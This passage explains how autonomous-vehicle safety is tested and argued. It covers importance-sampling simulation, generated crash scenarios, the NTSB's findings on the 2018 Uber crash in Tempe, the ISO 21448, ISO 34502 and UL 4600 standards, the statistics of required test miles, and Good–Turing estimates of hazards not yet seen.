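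For example, suppose another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and a driverless car crashes in 1% of these cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one in a million trips, so 100,000 ordinary simulations would probably contain no crash. If the engineers make the sharp cut-in happen on half of all trips, the same number of simulations will contain 50,000 cut-ins and about 500 crashes. The cut-in is now 5,000 times as common as in reality, so they count each crash as 1/5,000 of a crash. The corrected total is 0.1 crashes in 100,000 trips, which matches the true rate of one in a million.

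Choosing which events to oversample is much harder when many cars interact over a long trip. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose them. The cars around the test vehicle mostly drive as recorded drivers do, but at selected moments the network makes one of them do something dangerous.

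Feng and colleagues first trained a network to cause crashes using all of the data, but it made no progress because almost nothing dangerous happens in ordinary traffic. It learned to cause crashes after they removed the moments when no crash was near, which made up 99.3% of the time steps. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for autonomous vehicles, gives another driver running a red light as an example of a moment that stays in the data. Feng and colleagues then used the same approach for the harder task of choosing dangerous moves so that the weighted results would give an accurate crash rate in as few tests as possible.

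In a simulation of 400 metres of two-lane motorway, ordinary testing needed 190 million runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, while the new method needed about 91,000, or 2,100 times fewer. At a simulated German roundabout, it needed 2,370 times fewer runs than ordinary testing. The researchers report that the method reduced the number of tests by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 across all their experiments. These factors exclude the work of training the surrounding cars. The researchers also tested a real Lincoln car on two tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it.

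The motorway figures show the limits of oversampling. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the altered traffic as in the ordinary simulation, but the method reduced the number of tests only about 2,000-fold. By multiplication, 190 million ordinary runs contain about 30 crashes and 91,000 altered ones contain about 290. The method therefore needed roughly ten times as many crashes for the same precision, probably because the crashes had very different weights. In a later comment, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) warn that methods based on importance sampling can become very inefficient in complex scenes for a related reason. They add that the problem gets harder as cars improve, because researchers have fewer crashes to learn from.

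Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased in the sense that it matches the ordinary simulation on average. They checked the match for different types of crash, using 234 million ordinary runs. At the crash rate they report, those runs would have contained only about 37 crashes, so the check cannot be very precise for any one type. Neither method could correct an error that both simulations share. For example, both estimates would be wrong if real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones.

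### Scenarios from generative models

Researchers have used diffusion models to simulate traffic since at least 2022, and language models to invent dangerous driving scenarios since at least 2024. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise step by step into something that resembles its training data, such as the paths of several cars through a junction. Engineers can ask a language model for "a van that pulls out from behind a bus", which is easier than setting the position and speed of each vehicle.

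*AnchorDrive* (2026) combines the two approaches because single-stage methods often lack realism or are hard to control. A language model first drafts the scenario, and a diffusion model then regenerates it. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses language models as student and teacher to produce tests that lead to collisions. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a language model drafts a formal description of what each road user must do and when, and software produces matching scenarios. *SafeGen* (2026) creates video of dangerous scenes for driving systems that use models trained on both images and text.

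Developers can easily generate crashes, so they need a way to tell useful scenarios from pointless ones. *SaFeR* (2026) tests each scenario twice. In the first test, the car follows its recorded path without reacting, and the researchers count how often the new scenario causes a collision. In the second, driving software controls the car and tries to avoid the collision. If most scenarios cause a collision in the first test but not in the second, they are dangerous but the collisions are avoidable. This check would have helped with some of the three-aircraft encounters that Lee and colleagues found, in which one aircraft was between another below it and a third descending from above. They could not tell whether any system would have kept all three apart.

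The two scores are still an incomplete test of a generator. If the driving software avoids every crash, the scenarios have not revealed a fault in it. To find a fault, developers need scenarios in which the system under test crashes but another competent system does not. They also can't tell from the scores whether an engineer had already thought of a scenario, or whether it could happen on a real road.

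Developers often judge a scenario's realism by comparing it with recorded driving. *AnchorDrive* defines realism as speeds and accelerations close to those in real data, without unreasonable behaviour such as leaving the lane. But real drivers do leave their lanes, whether for a good reason or because they are asleep, so a strict filter could remove some of the scenarios that a driverless car most needs to practise. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) starts from real crashes, which ensures that such events can happen. However, crash data leave out the situations that people handle easily, so a developer who relied only on crash data would fall into the "human filter pitfall".

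### Events outside the simulator

Even the best search can find only failures made of events that the simulator can produce. Importance sampling, for example, lets engineers make rare events common and correct for this later, but it cannot make power cuts more common in a simulator that has none, because their probability is zero. The network that Feng and colleagues trained could change only how the surrounding cars drove, such as by making a driver cut in at the worst moment. It could not turn off a traffic light or put mud on a camera lens.

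In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had given instructions to both, but the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller who had told them to do the opposite. The ACAS X search could not have found a crew that kept disobeying because of a controller, since the simulated pilots in Lee and colleagues' tests always obeyed, after a delay of five seconds for the first instruction and three seconds for later ones. They could fly the wrong way during that delay, and the search did find near collisions that happened this way. Since the Überlingen accident was well known, an engineer could have added a disobedient crew to the simulator, but could much more easily have left out an equally dangerous mistake that had not yet happened.

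Other simplifications limited what the search could find. The simulated sensors had no random errors, and every simulated aircraft carried the same collision-avoidance system, although real aircraft often carry different ones. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended, and that the accident shows the need for ACAS Xr, a version of ACAS X that also covers helicopters.

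A simulator can also make some failures look too likely. ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic before it tells them to manoeuvre, but the simulator left out the effect of these warnings. A real pilot would be less likely to dive towards the other aircraft after such a warning, so Lee and colleagues judged these failures even rarer than their model predicted. Another near collision began with the aircraft in positions they might never reach in practice. The search took each starting position as given, so its estimate of the path's probability did not include the chance of the aircraft reaching that position.

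*A Systematic Approach for Creation of SOTIF's Unknown Unsafe Scenarios* (Singh, van Hassel and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for situations at a road junction that are dangerous, unexpected and reasonably probable. The search takes road users' behaviour from data recorded in the area. It can therefore find new and dangerous combinations of ordinary speeds and positions, but even with a score for novelty it cannot produce behaviour that is absent from the recordings.

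Engineers can add events that the simulator lacks, taking them from hazard lists written by experts, and let the search combine them. They can also compare the simulator with reality. The ACAS X team flew 279 planned encounters with real aircraft and used the results to correct their simulation tools. Airline pilots later flew with the system on ordinary flights across the United States for nine months. This trial showed that the system's early traffic warnings and tracking of other aircraft needed changes, although the team had already spent 15 months testing and adjusting the system in simulation.

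## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

Developers of driverless cars also test on public roads, with a person in the driver's seat to handle what the software can't yet. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was doing this in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when one of its test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself, and its operator was looking down.

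The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's record of how its software had interpreted each moment, so the board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is unusually detailed. The car was inside its operational design domain. For Tempe, Uber limited the speed (to 45 mph), type of road and weather, and allowed driving at night. The road was dry and had street lighting, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

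### The last six seconds

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. Its radar detected her first, then its lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stays still |
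| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Travels along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Travels along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

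The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers almost 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, so her earlier positions would have shown that she was crossing the road. Without them, the software predicted that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane, and in both cases the car's path looked clear.

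At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer round her. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software classed the situation as an emergency. This meant it could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or by changing the braking force faster than a set limit. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for emergencies, which it called *action suppression*. During the pause, the car did not brake while the software checked that the danger was real or the operator took over. Uber had added the pause because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently.

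When the pause ended, the car still could not avoid hitting Herzberg within its braking limits. The design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of a collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). The car had slowed by a few miles per hour only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

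Removing the pause alone would not have slowed the car much before impact. The car had already lost most of its chance to avoid the crash while the software was predicting the wrong movement. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from Herzberg when the pause began, and stopping in that distance would have required braking at about 0.85 g. Police tests found that the car could manage 0.92 g on that road, but Uber capped braking at 0.71 g and limited how fast it could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach that level. By a rough calculation, a car that started braking at once within those limits would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres (243 feet) away and could have stopped with moderate braking of less than 0.3 g.

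### A road rule used as a forecast

The software predicted an object's movement from its label and its position on a detailed map of the route. It assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was already in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

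The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This is slightly too strong, because the report also explains that the software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed. It could do so only if it quickly classified the person as a pedestrian and kept that classification. It never classified Herzberg, who was walking beside a bicycle, as a pedestrian.

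The missing goal closely matches a road rule. Arizona law requires pedestrians between two junctions with traffic signals to cross only at a marked crosswalk, and pedestrians who cross elsewhere must give way to vehicles. A programmer who assigns pedestrians a crossing goal only where the map shows a crosswalk is predicting that they will follow this rule. The NTSB does not record who made this choice or why, so this explanation is an inference from the design. Arizona law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting "any pedestrian on any roadway", and that duty would be pointless if nobody ever crossed in the wrong place.

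Drivers know that people cross roads away from crosswalks. The city knew it too, since it had put up four signs on the median prohibiting crossing and directing people to the crosswalk 380 feet to the north. A decorative brick pattern between the signs looked like a path.

Uber also trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers. The course included driving on a closed track where motorised dummies played pedestrians. Several operators, including the one in the crash, told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the car was driving itself. So people at Uber had thought of the scenario, but the software had no adequate response to it.

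This makes the case hard to place among the four kinds of omission. Uber may have decided to leave jaywalkers to the operator for the time being, since it told investigators that it had already planned some software changes before the crash. The crash was also a failure by combination. The software could handle, to some extent, a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, a person walking with a bicycle, or its own repeated changes of label, but it could not make a useful prediction when all three occurred together.

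The 50,000 earlier trips had not exposed the problem clearly enough for anyone to fix it. Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. None involved an Uber car hitting a pedestrian. Operators probably braked for some jaywalkers, and others must have got across in time, so the crash record gave little sign that the software handled jaywalkers badly.

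### The operator and the factory brakes

Someone driving the car normally would probably have avoided the crash. A driver who sees a person with a bicycle in the road at night can slow down without first deciding whether the person is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to avoid hitting her.

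But the operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. On her first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. On the second, she looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. The one-second pause was partly meant to give her time to take over, but the software didn't alert her when the pause began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

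Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. In autumn 2017, after a new tablet made recording easier, it moved to a single operator, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators. The change removed a second person who could watch the road and would have noticed the television show.

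The car also had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other. The brakes also had no rule for which system took priority if both sent commands.

After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 versions of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It would have started braking only 1.4 seconds before the original impact, but slowing down gave her enough time to walk clear. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British research centre, found some support for them when it repeated the situation on a test track with a dummy and the same model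 of car. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Each of these decisions had a practical reason, but together they left the car dependent on one person's attention. The software relied on the operator to handle emergencies, and if the operator's attention lapsed, there was no second operator to step in and the car's factory automatic braking was disabled. People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and the operator had already completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode.

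The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Marc Green objects in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB describes a loss of vigilance as inevitable, yet mainly blames the operator for it. His objection is persuasive as a criticism of the design. The operator chose to stream television, and Uber's rules prohibited phone use, but a safety plan that depends on hours of unbroken attention will eventually fail even with more careful operators.

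### What the NTSB recommended and what Uber changed

The NTSB found that Uber "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of its software's limitations. Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. The head of operations was also responsible for assessing those risks but had no experience in safety management.

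The six recommendations concern how companies and governments manage such risks:

- The federal road safety agency should require a safety report from every company that tests automated cars on public roads, and should assess those reports.
- Arizona should require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for crashes and inattentive operators, and should appoint experts to review the applications.
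- The association of state motor vehicle administrators should tell other states about the crash and encourage them to do the same.
- Uber should finish setting up a formal system for managing safety.

When the NTSB wrote its report, submitting a safety report was voluntary. Only 16 companies had submitted one, although 62 had permits to test in California alone. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving group, and the NTSB closed the recommendation to Uber in April 2024.

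None of the recommendations would have companies list the ways road users break the rules. A company that had overlooked jaywalkers could submit a long safety report without mentioning them. An outside reviewer might notice the omission, which is a good reason to have the reports assessed, but the reviewer would need to ask about behaviour the report leaves out.

Uber fixed the software's specific faults. The new version could predict that a pedestrian anywhere on the road was trying to cross, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber also removed the one-second pause, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a collision, and let the braking force build up four times as fast. It moved its own radars to another frequency, which let Volvo's emergency braking stay on.

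Uber then replayed the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at a distance of about 88 metres, and predicted that she would cross. It started braking more than 4 seconds before that impact and avoided her. From that distance, the car could have stopped by braking at about 0.25 g.

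The replay shows that the crash was avoidable with the sensors already on the car. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the new version included several at once. Uber also ran the simulation itself, on a case its engineers already knew. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the pause, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. False alarms could be more of a problem at 45 mph, the speed limit on the road where Herzberg died.

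### How analysts could have found the omission

A HAZOP team could have found this scenario in a few minutes if its model had included pedestrians' behaviour. Applying the guide word "other than" to the place where a pedestrian crosses gives a crossing away from a crosswalk. Applying it to an object's label would lead the team to ask what happens when the software mislabels an object and then changes the label.

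STPA is a better choice here because it also covers the operator. The analysts would write down that the software does not brake while a person is crossing ahead, then look for reasons. One is that the software predicts the person will stay still, and asking when it would predict this leads to the missing goal and the discarded positions. The operator is a second controller in the same diagram, so the analysts would also have to ask why she might not brake. They would find that she might not be looking, and that nothing alerted her when the software withheld braking.

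Searching in simulation would have been less reliable, because engineers who expect people to use crosswalks could easily build a simulator in which everyone does. Crash statistics would have helped more than usual. This stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years, but more than 70% of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen between junctions, according to a statement by NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg attached to the board's report. He called the sequence of events "predictable except for the exact time and place".

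The easiest method would have been to check the software against Uber's existing training course for operators. For each hazard in the course, an engineer could have asked what the software would do if the operator did nothing. The course covered jaywalkers, so this check would have exposed the gap in how the software handled them, without any new analysis or simulation.

It is harder to find assumptions when no such list exists. Engineers who share an assumption may not think to mention it, and in Uber's software the assumption that pedestrians use crosswalks appeared only as a missing goal. They could look at each place where the software uses a default and write down what must be true for the default to be safe. For example, treating unidentified objects as stationary is safe only if they don't move. Giving pedestrians no goal away from crosswalks is safe only if they don't cross there,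 or if the software reliably recognises them and measures their movement. A driver who read these conditions would question them.

Assumptions need to be checked as well as written down. Uber's procedures told operators to watch the road and keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber checked some recordings from the cameras inside its cars and found that 18 operators had broken its rule on phone use. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Supervisors still seldom looked at the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed those of the operator in Tempe.

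## ISO 21448: how a standard handles unknown driving scenarios

No part of Uber's car had failed when it hit Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, and its software ran as written. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on malfunctions, is little help with a crash like this because it assumes that a car is safe if it works as intended. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote a companion standard for cars that are dangerous even when they work as designed, publishing a preliminary version in January 2019, ten months after the crash, and the full standard, ISO 21448, in June 2022.

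### Harm without a broken part

ISO 21448 deals with the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). ISO (2022) gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on a highway. Every component works, but the software is not accurate enough to recognise that sign in that place. ISO calls a technical limit like this a *performance insufficiency*. A car can also have an *insufficiency of specification*, which is a gap in the description of what it should do, for example because nobody included an uncommon road sign. The changing labels in Uber's software were a performance insufficiency, and its missing goal for jaywalkers was an insufficiency of specification.

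These weaknesses do no harm until a triggering condition activates them, and even then something else usually has to go wrong. Braking for a road sign on an empty highway hurts nobody, but if a lorry is close behind, its driver may not be able to stop. ISO also gives a longer example that resembles the Tempe crash. A car steers itself on a highway under the driver's supervision, and a cabin camera checks that she is paying attention. One condition makes the car steer wrongly, and another stops the camera from detecting that she has looked away. Harm follows only if both conditions occur while she is not watching. ISO classes her inattention as *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, so the manufacturer has to plan for it.

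The standard applies to everything from driver assistance to driverless cars, and it includes staff who help a car remotely. It excludes deliberate abuse. Other standards cover broken parts and attacks on the car's computers.

### Four areas

ISO sorts scenarios by whether anyone has identified them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them. This gives four areas, shown here with examples added for illustration:

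| | The car is safe | The car is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A red light | A dark signal, after an analyst has found that the car drives through it |
| Unknown | A horse-drawn cart that nobody considered, which the car treats as a slow vehicle | A dark signal, before anyone has thought of it |

Engineers try to empty the right-hand column. Once an analyst has thought of the dark signal, it counts as known, and a programmer can make it safe by giving the car a workable response. The company can also change the operational design domain, for instance by keeping its cars off the road during power cuts. A scenario can therefore be known in ISO's sense and still be unforeseen.

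Known and unknown hazards require different evidence. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a review by ASAM, an association that develops vehicle-testing standards, describes the goal as proof that the car is safe in known scenarios and sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones. A company can reproduce a known scenario and watch what the car does, but it has to infer the risk of unidentified scenarios from how often it still finds new ones.

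### From the first specification to the road

The process has more stages in the standard, but six steps cover the main work. For the emergency brake, they might go as follows:

1. Define the function and its operational design domain. Engineers state the roads and speeds at which the brake should work and how hard it may brake. They assess hazards such as a collision from behind, and set an *acceptance criterion*, which defines how much risk they will tolerate.
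2. Find triggering conditions. The engineers look for limits in the sensors, the planning software and the brakes, and for circumstances that would expose them. A sign just beyond the crest of a hill might be one. If the response is unacceptable, they improve the system, restrict its use or have it hand control to the driver.
3. Test the known scenarios. They check sensing, planning and braking separately, then the whole car.
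4. Explore for unknown scenarios. Engineers can use long test drives, random variations in simulation, or search algorithms like the one that looked for failures in ACAS X.
5. Judge the residual risk. They compare the results with the acceptance criterion and decide whether to recommend release.
6. Monitor the system in use. ISO added this step in the 2022 edition, and Waymo's robotaxis show how much a company can still discover at this stage.

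A discovery at any step can send the engineers back to an earlier one. HAZOP and STPA fit the second step, and the standard's bibliography includes Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook*.

Triggering conditions can be ordinary. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, describes a road that is damp after rain. A car trained on dry and wet roads may treat the damp road as one or the other, when it needs a different response from both. He also describes a stop sign with a person's hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed and the person is a pedestrian, the car should stop, let her cross and drive on. If a road worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until he turns it round to "slow". A car may not learn this difference even if its training data includes plenty of people, poles and signs.

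ISO 21448 does not specify how safe a car must be. Its example acceptance criterion is one accident per X kilometres, and its example test target is Y hours without hazardous behaviour. Manufacturers must choose X and Y. The standard defines unreasonable risk as risk that people judge unacceptable in a certain context under "valid societal moral concepts". Two companies could therefore follow the same process and accept quite different risks. ASAM reviewed a draft of the standard and found that it lacked detail on how to combine simulation with test tracks and real driving.

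### Test scenarios and safety arguments

Engineers who want a more detailed way to choose scenarios can use ISO 34502 alongside ISO 21448. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022) covers limited-access highways, which normally have no traffic lights or pedestrians. Engineers look for *risk factors*, conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. ISO groups the resulting scenarios under three headings:

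- traffic, such as a car that cuts in
- perception, such as low sun that blinds a camera
- vehicle control, such as a gust of wind on a wet road

The analysis starts from the road and considers only general limits of the car, such as a sensor's physical range, so regulators can reuse the scenarios for different cars. However, it leaves out weaknesses in a particular car's software, such as the changing labels in Tempe. Engineers have to find those by analysing the car itself.

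Developers applying ISO 21448 look for unknown hazards by varying the details of known hazardous scenarios and running random tests within set limits. These methods are likely to find variants of the known scenarios, but unlikely to find an event involving an object that those scenarios don't include.

ISO 34502 also lets companies judge a car against a competent and careful human driver. The car passes if it prevents every accident that such a driver could have prevented. This is a sensible benchmark for a machine that replaces people, but engineers need a model of the driver to apply it. How quickly a driver brakes when another car cuts in is fairly easy to model, but how a driver works out whose turn it is at a dark junction is much harder.

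UL 4600, from the American organisation UL Standards & Engagement, focuses on the *safety case*, a developer's structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). A developer might claim that its car always stops when the map shows a signal and the camera finds no lit lamp, and support the claim with evidence such as track tests and a procedure for updating the map. A reviewer could then ask about a signal that the city installed yesterday. A safety case makes the developer's assumptions easier to challenge than a list of passed tests does, though the reviewer still has to notice when the argument omits a whole subject.

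UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) assumes that the vehicle drives without human supervision, so a developer who follows it cannot rely on an attentive person in the driver's seat the way Uber did.

All three standards are current, but ISO has started to revise ISO 21448. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards institute, gives 14 October 2025 as the start date. The revision reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, according to ISO's project record, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, and will replace the 2022 edition. ISO 34502 is still in its first edition, from November 2022, and ISO lists no revision. The latest edition of UL's standard is the third, from March 2023, which added autonomous lorries. ISO is also drafting a version of its SOTIF standard for earth-moving machinery.

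### How many miles without a death

A manufacturer that wants to rely on test driving has to decide how much is enough. In *Driving to safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers, which they took to be 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If a fleet causes deaths at random at a rate of *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is about *e*^(−*rn*). To rule out a rate of *r* or more with 95% confidence, the fleet must drive so far that this chance is only 5%:

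*e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln 20 ÷ *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*

With *r* = 1.09 ÷ 100,000,000, *n* is about 275 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the researchers used the binomial distribution. This gives practically the same answer. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. For a manufacturer choosing Y in ISO's example, that distance is 11 million hours of driving at the same speed.

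The fleet has to drive all 275 million miles without a death. If one occurs, the fleet must drive about 435 million miles in total, by the same calculation. Safe fleets would also often fail this test. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing, and one twice as safe would have a 22% chance. Even a fleet ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

An earlier calculation in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) used data on New York's taxis. The city's 13,437 medallion taxis drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes with a death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. A test fleet would have to drive at least three times that distance, roughly 400 million miles, without such a crash. As in the RAND calculation, the factor of three comes from ln 20.

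Estimating a death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. An estimate within 20% of the true rate, with 95% confidence, requires about 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the fleet of 100. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor asked why the fleet should be so small and suggested 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year. At 25 mph, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in about 14 years, but they would be on the road before anyone knew how safe they were.

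Both calculations assume that the test miles represent later use and that failures occur randomly and independently. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, object that cars with the same software share the same defects, so a hundred cars may all fail at the same junction for the same reason. In the mailing-list thread, Koopman (2025) adds that any software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier miles. A company that updates its software every week may never complete 275 million miles with one version. Koopman also points out that the human death rate varies with many factors, which makes a fair comparison difficult to choose.

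Peter Ladkin, another contributor, was disappointed that the RAND paper cited neither of two aerospace works, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini, that preceded it by almost a quarter of a century (Ladkin, 2025). Aircraft engineers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the same rule of three, they would need 3 billion failure-free hours to demonstrate this, or more than 340,000 years with one aircraft. Engineers in both industries therefore need other evidence, such as analysis of the design.

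### The long tail

A company also learns little from counting deaths about the hazards its cars have not yet encountered. Suppose a car is vulnerable to 10 common kinds of hazard, each occurring once per million miles, and 10,000 rare kinds, each occurring once per billion miles. The company drives 10 million miles and then fixes the car's vulnerability to every kind that has appeared.

| | 10 common kinds | 10,000 rare kinds |
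|---|---|---|
| Combined rate at the start | One event per 100,000 miles | One event per 100,000 miles |
| Events expected in 10 million miles | 100 | 100 |
| Kinds seen at least once | Nearly always all 10 | About 100, or 1% |
| Combined rate after the fixes | Almost zero | One event per 101,000 miles |

The car's rate of hazardous events has fallen by about half, from one per 50,000 miles to one per 101,000. The company has fixed about 110 kinds of hazardous event, but almost all of the improvement came from 10 of them. Another 10 million miles would improve the rate by only about 1%. To halve it again, the fleet would have to drive about 690 million more miles.

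Koopman (2018) presented a similar comparison at a NASA workshop, imagining two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average. The first car can meet 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs every 100 million miles. The second can meet 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs every 100 billion miles. After a billion miles, the engineers have seen each of the first car's kinds of surprise about ten times, and with luck they can fix them all. They have seen 1% of the second car's kinds. If they fix all of these, the average distance between that car's surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

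Nobody knows which of these cars is closer to a real one. In his position paper *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that a long tail could make it impossible to produce a safe car simply by driving it and fixing its failures. He thinks generalising from recorded events to whole classes of unusual situations will help.

Generalising from each failure could reduce hazards much further. For example, after a car has driven through a dark traffic signal, the engineers should also consider a signal with a bag over it and one that has fallen down. Suppose the 10,000 rare kinds belong to 200 classes of 50, and an engineer who sees one member can fix the whole class. In 10 million miles, the fleet would encounter about 39% of the classes, and the fixes would cut the total hazard rate to 30% of its original level, compared with 50% without generalising.

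### Events seen once

Koopman's two cars would each have about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, but nearly all of the first car's would be repeats, while nearly all of the second car's would be new. A company can use this difference to estimate how much of the hazard it has yet to see. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, so statisticians call the result the *Good–Turing estimate*.

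Suppose hazard kind *i* occurs at random at a rate of λᵢ per mile, and the fleet drives *N* miles.

1. The chance that kind *i* has not occurred is *e*^(−λᵢ*N*). The kinds that have not occurred therefore have an expected combined rate of *U* = Σ λᵢ*e*^(−λᵢ*N*) per mile, where Σ means a sum over all kinds.
2. The chance that kind *i* has occurred exactly once is λᵢ*N* × *e*^(−λᵢ*N*). The expected number of kinds seen once is the sum of these chances, which equals *N* × *U*.
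3. So *U* is about equal to the number of kinds seen once, divided by *N*.
4. The rate of all hazards, seen and unseen, is about equal to the number of all events divided by *N*.

Dividing the result of step 3 by that of step 4 removes *N*:

share of the hazard rate still unseen ≈ events seen once ÷ all events

The 10 million miles in the long-tail example produce about 200 events. About 99 of them come from rare kinds that appear once, and nearly every common kind appears several times. The estimate is 99 ÷ 200, or 49.5%. The direct calculation gives the same share, because the unseen kinds produce 9.9 of the original 20 events per million miles. The count would vary by chance, so the estimate would usually fall between about 43% and 56%.

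The formula gives almost zero for the first of Koopman's cars and 99% for the second. With only a good record of the events, the engineers can judge whether their next test miles are likely to be worth the cost. They don't need to know how many kinds of event exist or how often each one occurs.

### How the estimate can go wrong

The estimate depends on how the engineers sort events into kinds. It is 100% if they describe events in enough detail to make each one unique, and zero if they use a few broad labels, such as "pedestrian in the road", so that no kind appears only once, yet the car is equally dangerous in both cases. A sensible rule is to put two events in the same kind only if one fix handles both. Under this rule, a pedestrian pushing a bicycle would have been a separate kind for Uber's software, because its ability to predict the path of someone on foot did not help it with Herzberg.

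Events can also arrive in clusters. If one power cut causes 100 cars to drive through dark traffic signals in an evening, the record in the long-tail example grows from 200 events to 300. The number of hazards seen once stays at 99, so the estimated share drops from about a half to a third, although the car is no safer. The rate of unseen hazards, about one event per 101,000 miles, does not change, so a company should report it as well as the share.

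An event can enter the record only if someone notices it. If a car drives through a dark junction while nobody is crossing, its mistake may go unnoticed. Koopman argues that a potentially severe event is a safety problem even if it causes no harm, because a growing fleet cannot rely on luck to prevent harm.

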